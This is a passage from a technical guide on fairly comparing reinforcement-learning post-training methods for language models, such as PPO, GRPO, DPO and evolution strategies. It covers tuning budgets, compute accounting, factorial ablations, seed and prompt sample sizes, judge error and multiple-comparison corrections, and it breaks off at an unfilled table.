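$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If four copies get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the values of $z_i$ are 1.73 and −0.58, as in GRPO, but they apply to changes in the weights instead of to answers. The weights move towards the first copy's change and away from the other three. The method doesn't use token probabilities, so it needs no ratios, clips or value model.

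Evolution strategies only run the model forwards, so they don't have to store gradients or the intermediate results of each layer. Ba and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with 32 randomly changed copies per update, surprisingly few for so many weights, using about the same amount of computation as GRPO with eight answers per prompt. They found that larger models needed fewer copies. Evolution strategies improved accuracy on a single try less than GRPO did, but made it more likely that at least one of many tries was correct.

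All of these tests used checkable rewards and had no KL penalty. Comparing evolution strategies with PPO on the RLHF objective would require subtracting the penalty from each copy's reward. The two methods would still maximize slightly different things, because evolution strategies increase the average reward of models close to the current one, which favors weights that still work after small random changes.

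### Components, memory and claimed benefits

The model counts below assume a learned reward model. They include a reference model for every online policy-gradient method, although developers often omit it with DAPO or CISPO. Using a checkable reward instead removes one model from every row except offline DPO, which doesn't use a reward model.

| Method | Component changed | Models in memory | Main claimed benefit |
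|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 4, of which 2 in training | Credit for individual tokens |
| REINFORCE | A running average of rewards replaces the value model | 3 | Simplicity |
| RLOO | The other answers' average reward replaces the value model | 3 | Less noise than REINFORCE, without a value model |
| GRPO | The group's average and standard deviation replace the value model; KL penalty moves to the loss | 3 | Less memory than PPO |
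| Dr. GRPO | No division by standard deviation or answer length | 3 | Removes GRPO's biases towards certain prompts and lengths |
| DAPO | Higher upper clip limit; skips prompts with equal rewards; equal weight for all tokens | 3 | More varied answers and fewer wasted updates |
| GSPO | One probability ratio for the whole answer | 3 | Stability with long answers and very large models |
| CISPO | Caps the weight instead of removing the gradient | 3 | Keeps learning from rare tokens |
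| DPPO | Limits the probability moved instead of the ratio | 3 | Faster and more stable training |
| DPO, offline | Fixed preference pairs replace sampling and the reward model | 2 | No reward model or sampling |
| DPO, online | A loss on pairs of fresh answers replaces the policy gradient | 3 | DPO's simple loss with up-to-date answers |
| Best-of-n training | Imitation of the best answer replaces the policy gradient | 2, or 3 with a KL penalty | Ordinary supervised training |
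| Evolution strategies | Random changes to the weights replace backpropagation | 2, neither with stored gradients | Low memory use and more varied solutions |

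## Setting up a fair comparison

A claim that one algorithm beats another is incomplete unless it specifies the task, model size, compute budget and rule for tuning, because changing any of these can change the winner. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran four algorithms on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the order from best to worst was DDPG, ACKTR, PPO and TRPO. On Hopper, which has one leg, the order was reversed. Some neighbouring scores were too close to separate, but DDPG clearly beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and clearly lost to it on Hopper.

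A complete claim about RLHF might be: "Starting from this 7-billion-parameter model and this reward model, with 24 tuning trials per method and 500 GPU-hours per final run, people prefer method A's answers to method B's on new chat prompts." Researchers should write down the claim, and the result that would count against it, before the first run. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is it RL or Data?*, which compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning on a counting task. One prediction was that rejection sampling would recover most of GRPO's lead if it trained only on prompts the starting model sometimes solved, but it recovered none.

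Scores also need reference points. Chaudhry's starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems, and one GRPO run raised this to 78.7%. With the same recipe, rewarding any answer in the right format lowered the score to 63.7%, and random rewards lowered it to 47.7%, so the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. With a learned reward, the starting model and best-of-n sampling are useful reference points.

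### What to hold fixed

Every method should use the same starting model, reward model, training prompts, length limit, test prompts and judge. The methods should also share as much code as possible. When Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same settings on HalfCheetah, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. If two methods come from different code bases, even a large gap between their scores may be due to the code rather than the algorithms.

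Methods that share code also share its bugs. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built a framework for 51 algorithms in which the offline methods differ only in their loss functions. The component that orders the training data ignored the random seed, so nearly all offline runs with supposedly different seeds were identical. Li later fixed the bug and repeated some of the experiments. A shared bug can also favor one method. For example, a sampler that miscalculates token probabilities would harm online methods but not offline DPO.

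A length limit can also favor one method. Chaudhry cut answers off at 4,352 tokens and counted every unfinished one as wrong, and GRPO made the model write longer answers. To see how much the limit could matter on the ordinary test, Chaudhry counted all unfinished answers from rejection sampling as correct and all those from GRPO as wrong. GRPO still led by at least 6.0 points. On a harder set of problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of each GRPO run's answers, which was too many to support a conclusion.

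Whether to fix the KL coefficient $\beta$ across methods depends on the claim. If the claim is about how well each method optimizes $J$, then $\beta$ is part of the objective, and every method needs the same form of KL penalty and the same effective $\beta$ after any reward normalization. If the claim is about which method's outputs people prefer, $\beta$ is a setting to tune for each method.

Researchers can also stop training at a chosen KL divergence instead of after a fixed number of steps. *GOPO* (2026), which compares GRPO with a method based on ranked rewards, takes the divergence that a 1.7-billion-parameter model reaches after 500 steps and uses it as the limit for other model sizes. However, its stopping rule tracks only the divergence of the ranked-reward method. GRPO could have a higher or lower divergence after the same number of steps, so a fair test would apply the limit to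 each method separately.

### What to tune separately

The most important setting to tune separately is the policy's learning rate. In late 2023, Lambert reported in the Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that DPO seemed to need unusually low learning rates, such as $5\times10^{-7}$. An Nvidia comparison that slightly favored PPO had used $9\times10^{-6}$, 18 times as high.

Methods need different learning rates partly because they take different numbers of steps. On one of Chaudhry's prompt sets, rejection sampling took 1,992 optimizer steps and GRPO took 300. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the gradient's size, so with the same learning rate, rejection sampling could move the weights up to 6.6 times as far.

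The invented win rates below show how a shared learning rate can decide a comparison.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 58% | 66% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 62% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 65% | 51% |

At a shared learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, A wins by 1 point. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ it wins by 14, and at 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ it loses by 8. If each method uses its own best rate, B wins by 1 point. A did best at the highest rate tested and B at the lowest, so the researchers should try higher rates for A and lower ones for B before they report anything.

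Even a setting that looks neutral can have this effect. Henderson and colleagues gave PPO and TRPO a larger policy network on Hopper, using OpenAI's code for both. TRPO's score rose from 2,828 to 2,909, while PPO's fell from 2,790 to 61. They suggest that PPO may need a different clip range or learning rate with a larger network. A comparison using only the larger network would have made PPO look far worse than TRPO.

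Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This design removes differences in code, but it can't distinguish a weak algorithm from one run at the wrong learning rate. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing a new method with GRPO at three learning rates, using each method's preferred KL setting at each rate. The new method's best accuracy was 5.4 to 6.8 points higher at all three, so a single lucky learning rate probably doesn't explain the lead.

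The other settings to tune depend on the method. PPO requires tuning the value model's learning rate, $\lambda$ and the amount of value pretraining. Shan and colleagues trained PPO's value model at five times the policy's learning rate. Critic-free methods require tuning the number of answers per prompt, and offline DPO requires tuning the number of passes over its data.

### Equal tuning budgets

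*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing at least the same number of configurations for every algorithm. For example, if an algorithm with one setting to tune is tested at six values, an algorithm with two settings could be tested at three values of one and two of the other, which is also six configurations.

This rule puts PPO at a disadvantage because it has more settings. With 24 trials, a grid for a method with two settings can cover six learning rates and four values of $\beta$. A PPO grid that also includes the value learning rate and $\lambda$ can cover only three values of one setting and two of each of the others. Random search reduces the problem by drawing every setting at random from a declared range, so 24 trials test 24 different learning rates. PPO may still need more trials, which is a drawback for anyone who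 uses it. Researchers can show this by plotting the best score found against the number of trials. Someone who can run only five trials may reasonably choose a different algorithm from someone who can run 100.

Equal numbers of trials are also not enough if they vary the wrong settings. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. It varied three settings per algorithm, with three values each, chosen in consultation with the methods' designers. PPO's settings were the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The search left out $\lambda$, the clip range and the value model's learning rate. On two of the three tasks, PPO's best learning rate was the lowest value in the declared range, so a lower one might have worked better. Some other methods' best learning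 rates were $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't in the declared range, so it's unclear which values each method received.

Tuning also inflates scores. Suppose every configuration of a method has a true win rate of 60%, but measured win rates vary between trials with a standard deviation of two points. The best of six trials will average about 62.5%, and the best of 24 will average about 63.9%. A method given 24 trials can therefore appear about 1.4 points better than an equally good method given six.

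As a starting point, Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure in which researchers choose a configuration from the tuning runs, then train it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. Researchers training language models should also use one set of prompts for tuning and another for the final test. Chaudhry tuned on 100 problems and tested on 300 others, and the two sets shared no problems or problem structures.

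The two-stage result can still underestimate an algorithm's best performance, because a noisy search may choose the wrong configuration. Patterson and colleagues measure this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tuning runs and picking the best configuration each time. Their example uses ten runs per configuration. With 24 configurations at 50 GPU-hours per run, that would take 12,000 GPU-hours for each method, which is impractical for most language-model studies.

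An unequal tuning budget is justified when it favors the method expected to lose. Chaudhry tested nine configurations of rejection sampling on each prompt set but only one GRPO recipe. GRPO still won, so rejection sampling probably did not lose for lack of tuning. If rejection sampling had won, the result would have been ambiguous, because the extra tuning could have explained it.

Researchers usually understand their own method better than the baseline. Patterson and colleagues show that DQN, a standard algorithm, performs poorly on a simulated moon landing with settings tuned for another task, but much better after retuning. They recommend comparing methods on tasks where the baseline's designers already got good results. In RLHF, a team could first check that its PPO code reproduces published results on OpenAI's summarization task. If it doesn't, beating that code is only weak evidence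 that a new method is better than PPO.

### Counting compute

Researchers can match runs by sampled answers, training steps or GPU-hours, and the choice can change which algorithm wins. PPO uses more compute per answer because it also trains a value model, while methods without one use more answers per prompt.

In an invented example, both methods use 100 prompts per step. PPO samples one answer per prompt, and the critic-free method samples four. For every 1,000 answers, sampling and scoring take 2 GPU-hours, updating the policy takes 1, and updating PPO's value model takes 1. PPO therefore uses 4 GPU-hours per 1,000 answers, and the critic-free method uses 3. After 300 steps, the critic-free method has used 120,000 answers and 360 GPU-hours, and scores 62%.

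| What PPO matches | PPO steps | PPO answers | PPO GPU-hours | PPO score | Critic-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 300 | 30,000 | 120 | 55% | 62% |
| GPU-hours | 900 | 90,000 | 360 | 61% | 62% |
| Sampled answers | 1,200 | 120,000 | 480 | 64% | 62% |

The critic-free method scores much higher than PPO at equal steps and slightly higher at equal GPU-hours, but PPO scores higher at equal samples. GPU-hours are closest to what a developer pays for, but they depend on the hardware, the software and the length of the answers. If sampling took 10 GPU-hours per 1,000 answers instead of 2, PPO could generate about 110,000 answers in the same GPU-hours as the critic-free run. It would then score about 63%, which is higher than the critic-free method's score.

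The share of time spent on sampling therefore has to be measured. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports 32 seconds of sampling and 327 seconds of training per GRPO step. In that system, adding a value model that took as long to train as the policy would make each step 1.9 times as long. The same value model would lengthen a step by a much smaller proportion if sampling took most of the time.

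A percentage saving in one phase of training is a smaller percentage of the whole run. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) reports faster policy updates, but its method leaves sampling unchanged. If updates take half of each step, cutting their time by 40% shortens the step by 20%. The comparison should also count value-model pretraining, discarded answers, failed runs and tuning.

No comparison can match every quantity. On Chaudhry's easy prompts, rejection sampling and GRPO both sampled 19,200 answers, but rejection sampling trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million. On the mixed-difficulty prompts, GRPO trained on more tokens, 23.0 million to rejection sampling's 15.9 million. Chaudhry deliberately left this difference in place because GRPO learns from failed answers as well as correct ones. The best solution is to match the quantity named in the claim and report the others.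 *FSPO* (2026), for example, declares equal budgets for tokens, steps and compute, and reports the amounts each seed actually used.

Patterson and colleagues note that shortening Atari experiments dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms, possibly because short runs favor methods that learn aggressively. A comparison should therefore show scores throughout training, so readers can see whether one method is about to overtake another.

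### Attributing a gain to a component

If a new method changes both the baseline and the update limit, comparing it with GRPO doesn't show which change helped. A factorial design trains every combination of the two, so the effect of each can be measured separately. In the invented example below, each run uses either a group baseline or a value model, and either PPO's clip or DPPO's limit on how far probabilities can move.

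| | PPO's clip | DPPO's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Group baseline | 50% | 54% |
| Value model | 53% | 61% |

The value model adds three points with PPO's clip and seven with DPPO's limit. DPPO's limit adds four points with the group baseline and eight with the value model. Using both the value model and DPPO's limit adds 11 points over the version with the group baseline and PPO's clip, four more than the sum of their separate gains over that version. This extra gain is called an interaction.

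The design also uses runs efficiently. With six runs of each combination, researchers can estimate the average effect of the value model from 12 runs with it and 12 without it, then use the same 24 runs to compare the update limits, again 12 against 12. The interaction is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of either average effect.

Each of the four combinations needs its own tuning, but all four need the same number of answers per prompt and the same KL penalty. If the versions with a value model drew one answer per prompt and the others drew eight, a difference in results could come from either the value model or the number of answers. Each batch also needs several updates, because otherwise the two limits may never take effect.

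Many papers change one component at a time. *DCPO* (2025) adds each of three changes to GRPO separately and then adds all three. This shows whether the total gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but not which components work well together. A full factorial design would show that by testing every combination, but it would require eight versions instead of five.

Removing components one at a time has a similar weakness. In *VAPO*, the drops from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, but all seven together raised the score by only 55. The changes depend on one another, so the drop from removing a component doesn't measure its share of the gain.

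A missing combination can undermine a factorial design. Li found that the ranking of methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter runs all used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. To separate the effects of size and LoRA, Li crossed model size with LoRA and full training. LoRA changed scores by at most 1.6 points at 3 billion parameters, so Li concluded that size caused the new ranking. That is plausible, but Li couldn't run full training at 7 billion parameters, so LoRA might have changed the ranking only at the larger size.

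Testing every combination of components, known as a full factorial design, quickly becomes impractical, since ten on-off choices give 1,024 combinations. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) used more than 250,000 experiments to study a broad set of choices on five simulated control tasks. Language-model researchers can run only a tiny fraction of that number, so they have to pick the two or three choices most likely to matter.

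### Simulating human preferences

Human comparisons are too expensive to collect for every checkpoint of every run. A cheaper test replaces people with a strong reward model, called the gold model. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, is trained on those choices. Each algorithm then trains a policy on the proxy's scores. Researchers score the policies' answers with the gold model and plot both models' scores against KL divergence. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

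In this simulation, the true reward is known for every answer. Researchers can also vary the number of labels or add errors to them, then check whether the best algorithm changes. But they should limit access to the gold model during tuning, because choosing among hundreds of checkpoints by gold score would be like having unlimited human feedback, which no real developer has.

The main limitation is that the gold model replaces human judges. If the gold model and the proxy come from the same family, both may overrate long or confident answers, and the simulation would count those mistakes as true quality. The gold model also follows one scoring rule, whereas people disagree and change their minds. A simulation is therefore best for deciding which methods and checkpoints people should judge. Some of those checkpoints should have high KL divergence, where the gold model is least reliable.

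Spangher and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test. They trained policies with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and judged them with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model didn't supply the training labels. On summaries, GRPO was one point behind the leaders when scored by the smaller model and six points ahead when scored by the larger one, so the choice of judge affected the ranking.

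The larger judge had an estimated accuracy of 70%. If its errors were random, a method that produced the better summary in every comparison would score 70% on average, yet GRPO scored 75%. The difference could be due to chance, or these comparisons could have been easier than the ones used to measure accuracy, or the judge could have been biased toward the style of GRPO's summaries.

### Checking the ranking at a larger size

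Rankings from small models can reverse at larger sizes, so a comparison meant for large models needs to include a test on large models. Researchers can first run every method at two or three small sizes within one model family and look for a trend. If method A leads method B by four points at 1 billion parameters and by two at 3 billion, its lead may disappear at 7 billion, so the larger test should include B even though it lost both small ones.

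The larger runs need their own learning rates, because the best rate for a small model may not suit a large one. Researchers should also decide in advance whether the reward model will grow with the policy. If both grow, either could have caused a change in the ranking. Testing two methods at the larger size can confirm or overturn their order, but it can't show whether a method eliminated at the small size would have won at the larger one.

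### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a team compares four methods, which could be the four combinations in the factorial example. All the figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning four methods | 4 × 24 | 50 | 4,800 |
| Final runs of four methods | 4 × 6 | 500 | 12,000 |
| **Small-model comparison** | **120** | | **16,800** |
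| Larger check of two methods | 2 × 3 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **126** | | **46,800** |

At Li's estimate of about $3 per GPU-hour, the small-model comparison would cost roughly $50,000 and the total would be $140,000. Li's own study used about 235 GPU-hours and cost only about $705, mostly because its runs were short and its models small. The budget excludes reward-model training, human judgments, failed runs and staff time.

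The tuning trials last only a tenth as long as the final runs, so they may favor high learning rates that cause training to collapse later. Running the two best configurations of each method once at full length would add 4,000 GPU-hours and catch some of these failures. The larger models also need some tuning. Testing three learning rates for each of the two methods, at 500 GPU-hours per trial, would add another 3,000.

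A team that doesn't have this much compute should probably compare fewer methods rather than tune each one less. Dropping one method saves 4,200 GPU-hours before the larger check. Cutting every method from 24 tuning trials to six would save only 3,600, and it would leave every result open to the objection that one method was badly tuned.

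## How many runs and test prompts a comparison needs

The hypothetical budget allowed six final runs of each method. Whether six are enough depends on how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Training the same method again with a new seed produces a different model with a different score. The score also changes when a team tests the same model on new prompts or samples new answers to the old ones. The judge, whether a person, a reward model or an answer checker, also makes mistakes.

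More test prompts give a more precise score for one trained model, but they can't show what the same algorithm would have produced with another seed. Suppose the scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Two runs of the same algorithm then differ by at least two points about half the time, even with unlimited test prompts. If each method has $R$ runs and every model answers the same $P$ prompts, the variance of the difference between the methods' average scores is roughly

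$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the difference between the methods varies from prompt to prompt. Adding prompts shrinks only the term with $P$.

### Training runs per method

The standard formula for the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ between two averages is

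$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and ask for an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. The two $z$ values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes $n\approx 15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. Detecting a one-point difference takes 76 runs per method if the seed standard deviation is 2.2 points, but only three if it is 0.4. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, the 0.4-point case takes four runs per method instead of three. With six runs per method, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points if the standard deviation is 0.4, and about 4 points if it is 2.2.

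Published runs suggest that 0.4 is typical of one kind of score. Shan and colleagues trained GRPO and VC-PPO, the version of PPO with a pretrained value model, three times each. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for GRPO and VEPO, a variant that encourages variety among correct answers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs and ran three of its training conditions with three seeds each.

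| Study | Score | Model size | Seed standard deviation (points) | Runs per method for a one-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Average of six math benchmarks | 8B | 0.4 | 3 |
| Shan and colleagues | AIME 2024 alone | 8B | 1.2 | 23 |
| Fu and colleagues | Average of six math benchmarks | 1.5B and 7B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 to 6 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming problems solved | 32B | up to 0.5 | up to 4 |
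| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming problems solved | 7B | 0.7 to 1.0 | 8 to 16 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Hard problems failed because of a bug | 32B | 0.7 to 3.3 | 8 to 171 |

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the estimate is 0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. Combining the six estimates for averages of math benchmarks gives a more precise range. If they all reflect the same true standard deviation, it is probably between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so four to ten runs per method should be enough to detect a one-point difference.

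These low figures may not apply to RLHF, because they all come from runs with checkable rewards. In Huang and colleagues' summarization study, which used a learned reward, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended with win rates below 20%. If one run in four ends at 20% and the rest at 60%, the standard deviation is 17 points, and the failure rate is more informative than a small difference in averages. A bug can also hide variation. Li's framework, oxRL, ignored the seed in most of its offline runs.

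Even a few runs are expensive for large models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one run of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 11,000 GPU-hours when the model reasoned without tools. Comparing two methods with four runs each would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $270,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Using the same seeds for both methods may reduce the number of runs needed. VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points across Fu and colleagues' three shared seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with about 0.76 if the two methods' scores had varied independently. Counting on such a large benefit would be risky, because three pairs are too few to show how strongly the two methods' scores are usually correlated. A shared seed can also give both methods the same prompts in the same order, but their policies soon start to write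 different answers.

A single run of a new method is hard to interpret, even when the baselines have several runs. Shan and colleagues say the policy trained with their generative critic is clearly distinguished from both baselines. It scored 51.9 in its one run, while GRPO averaged 50.0 and VC-PPO averaged 50.9. The lead over GRPO is clear. But if the new method varies as much as the baselines do, the 95% interval for its lead over VC-PPO runs from −0.3 to 2.4 points, so that lead could be luck.

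### Test prompts for a win rate

Suppose one model beats a fixed opponent, such as the reference model, on 66% of prompts and another beats it on 60%. For two proportions the formula is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.464}{0.0036}\approx 1{,}000$$

independent prompts per model. With 200 prompts per model, the difference would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detecting it.

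Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some are easy or hard for both models. Only prompts where one model wins and the other loses help to separate them. If the first model alone wins on 13% of prompts and the second alone on 7%, the difference is still six points, but about 430 shared prompts are enough. If the two models' results are unrelated, one wins and the other loses on 47% of prompts, and the test still needs about 1,000.

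McNemar's test uses this idea by ignoring prompts with the same result for both models and checking whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used it to compare one model's answers to two wordings of 1,800 logic problems. The model answered 278 problems correctly only in the original wording and 314 only in the new one. The two-point difference in accuracy wasn't significant, since 592 coin flips produce a gap of at least 36 between heads and tails about 14% of the time. Pairing the problems reduced the variance by only about a fifth, because the two wordings gave different results on a third of them.

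### The "sober look" at reasoning results

Many reasoning benchmarks are far smaller than this. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine released models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling answers. Their tests included AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. On AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

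The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations, but the upper figure can't be right for AIME. If a model answers the 30 AIME questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst evaluations. In the paper's later results, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7.

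Running the same model on five computing clusters also changed its AIME score by up to eight points, although some of that is probably sampling noise. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's average over three seeds from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's at 26.6%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with the same software, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger benchmarks. Most of the models trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed little reliable improvement over it. The three OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, gained only 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024. Training from base models produced larger gains. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500-question MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%,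 with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less. LIMR, also trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained ten points on AIME 2024 but lost about one on AIME 2025, which suggests that its training recipe was overfitted to the older test.

One recommendation for small benchmarks is to use at least ten evaluation seeds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds, so the average of ten evaluations has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But all ten evaluations use the same 30 questions. Based on the mean and standard deviation above, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 6.7 points when estimating how the model would do on similar problems. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of this error.

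Noise from sampling test answers can also be mistaken for variation between training runs. Shan and colleagues averaged 16 answers per AIME problem. If their models were as variable as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of $4.8/\sqrt{16}=1.2$ points, enough to account for all the variation they found between training seeds on that benchmark. More answers per problem might therefore help them as much as more training runs.

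The sober look study tested one released checkpoint per recipe. Testing each checkpoint with ten seeds shows whether it is better than its starting model, but not whether training with the same algorithm again would produce an equally good one.

### Judge error

Suppose a judge picks the right winner 70% of the time, whichever model deserves to win. If a model truly wins on 90% of prompts, the judge recognizes 70% of those wins and mistakes 30% of the losses for wins. The measured win rate is

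$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=66\%.$$

A judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies a win rate's distance from 50% by $2a-1$. A realistic accuracy is 70%, which Spangher and colleagues estimated for their judge, and it gives a factor of 0.4. True win rates of 66% and 60% would then be measured as 56.4% and 54%, and detecting the difference would take about 6,700 independent prompts per model instead of 1,000.

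A researcher can reverse the calculation to estimate the true win rate from the measured one, but the result is sensitive to the estimate of the judge's accuracy. A measured win rate of 66% implies a true win rate of 90% if the judge is right 70% of the time and 82% if it is right 75% of the time. If the judge is right 65% of the time, the implied win rate is 103%, which is impossible.

Errors that favor one method are worse, because they can show a difference where none exists. Suppose methods A and B both truly win 60% of the time, but A writes longer answers and the judge favors length. The judge misses 20% of A's wins and counts 40% of A's losses as wins. For B, it misses 40% of wins and counts 20% of losses as wins. A's measured win rate is then 64% and B's is 44%, although the judge is right about 70% of the time overall. Using more prompts would only make this false difference look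 more certain.

A partial remedy is to recheck a sample of judgments with a better judge, separately for each method. *Correctness vs Efficiency* sorted failed programs into slow ones and incorrect ones, then reran the slow ones with 100 times the time limit and had a language model examine those that still didn't finish. Among models that could use tools, this reclassified 5% of the slow programs as incorrect for the model trained with the loosest tests, and 22.5% for the one trained with the strictest. The error rate therefore depended on the training method, but correcting the errors didn't remove the main trade-off between slow and incorrect programs.

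### Many comparisons and many settings

With a 5% significance threshold, each comparison between equally good algorithms has a 5% chance of a false positive. Seventeen such algorithms form 136 pairs, so about seven pairs would show a significant difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each comparison at 5% divided by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

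The results in *A Sober Look* show the effect. Nine of the models it retested started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The table gives the four smallest p-values from t-tests on the published AIME 2024 averages and standard deviations.

| Model | Change from the starting model (points) | p-value | Holm's limit | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 0.002 | 0.0056 | yes |
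| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | yes |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | no |
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | no |

Without the correction, all four changes would count as significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the gains aren't significant because they fall within the spread of the starting model's individual evaluations. That standard is too strict for an average of ten evaluations, which varies much less than a single one. Two of the gains on AIME 2024 are significant under the corrected tests, but only DeepScaleR's improvement held up well across benchmarks in their study.

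Applying the Bonferroni correction to all six pairs of four methods increases the number of runs needed by about 54%, from 76 to 118 in the noisier example. A team that only wants to compare PPO with each of the three other methods should say so in advance and correct for three comparisons.

Tuning inflates scores for the same reason. A search over three values for each of three settings has 27 configurations. If all 27 are equally good and their measured scores vary independently, the top scorer will on average look about two standard errors better than it is, unless the researchers rerun it. If the true win rate is 60% and each configuration is tested on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the top scorer will appear to win about 67% of the time. Choosing a run's best checkpoint by its test score also inflates the result.

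### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With five runs per method, a program draws five runs of each method at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the averages. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the claim is about algorithms, the program has to resample whole training runs, because resampling only prompts leaves out the variation between seeds.

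The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. In Shan and colleagues' three-seed comparison, VC-PPO scored 0.89 points higher than GRPO on average. A bootstrap over the runs gives an interval of 0.37 to 1.41, which seems to show that VC-PPO is better. But the usual t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating variation from so few runs, is −0.05 to 1.83 and includes zero.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 12, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 65, the ordinary mean is 55 and the interquartile mean is 60.5. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one extreme run than the ordinary mean, and less noisy than the median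 when scores are normally distributed.

The interquartile mean can discard a failed run, which may be the most important one for RLHF, so researchers should report the share of failed runs next to it. They also need to be careful when pooling benchmarks. In the six used by Shan and colleagues, the lowest scores all come from AIME and the highest from AMC and MATH500, so the interquartile mean of the raw scores would mostly discard the hardest and easiest benchmarks, whether or not any run had failed. Measuring each score as a change from the starting model reduces this problem.

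### Concluding that two methods are equivalent

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good. For example, Shan and colleagues write that GRPO and VC-PPO performed similarly, but the t-interval includes a VC-PPO lead of up to 1.8 points, which many developers would care about.

To show equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. A developer might accept a loss of one point to avoid training a value model. The standard procedure tests separately whether the difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of one point, the possible outcomes are:

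| 90% interval for A minus B (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
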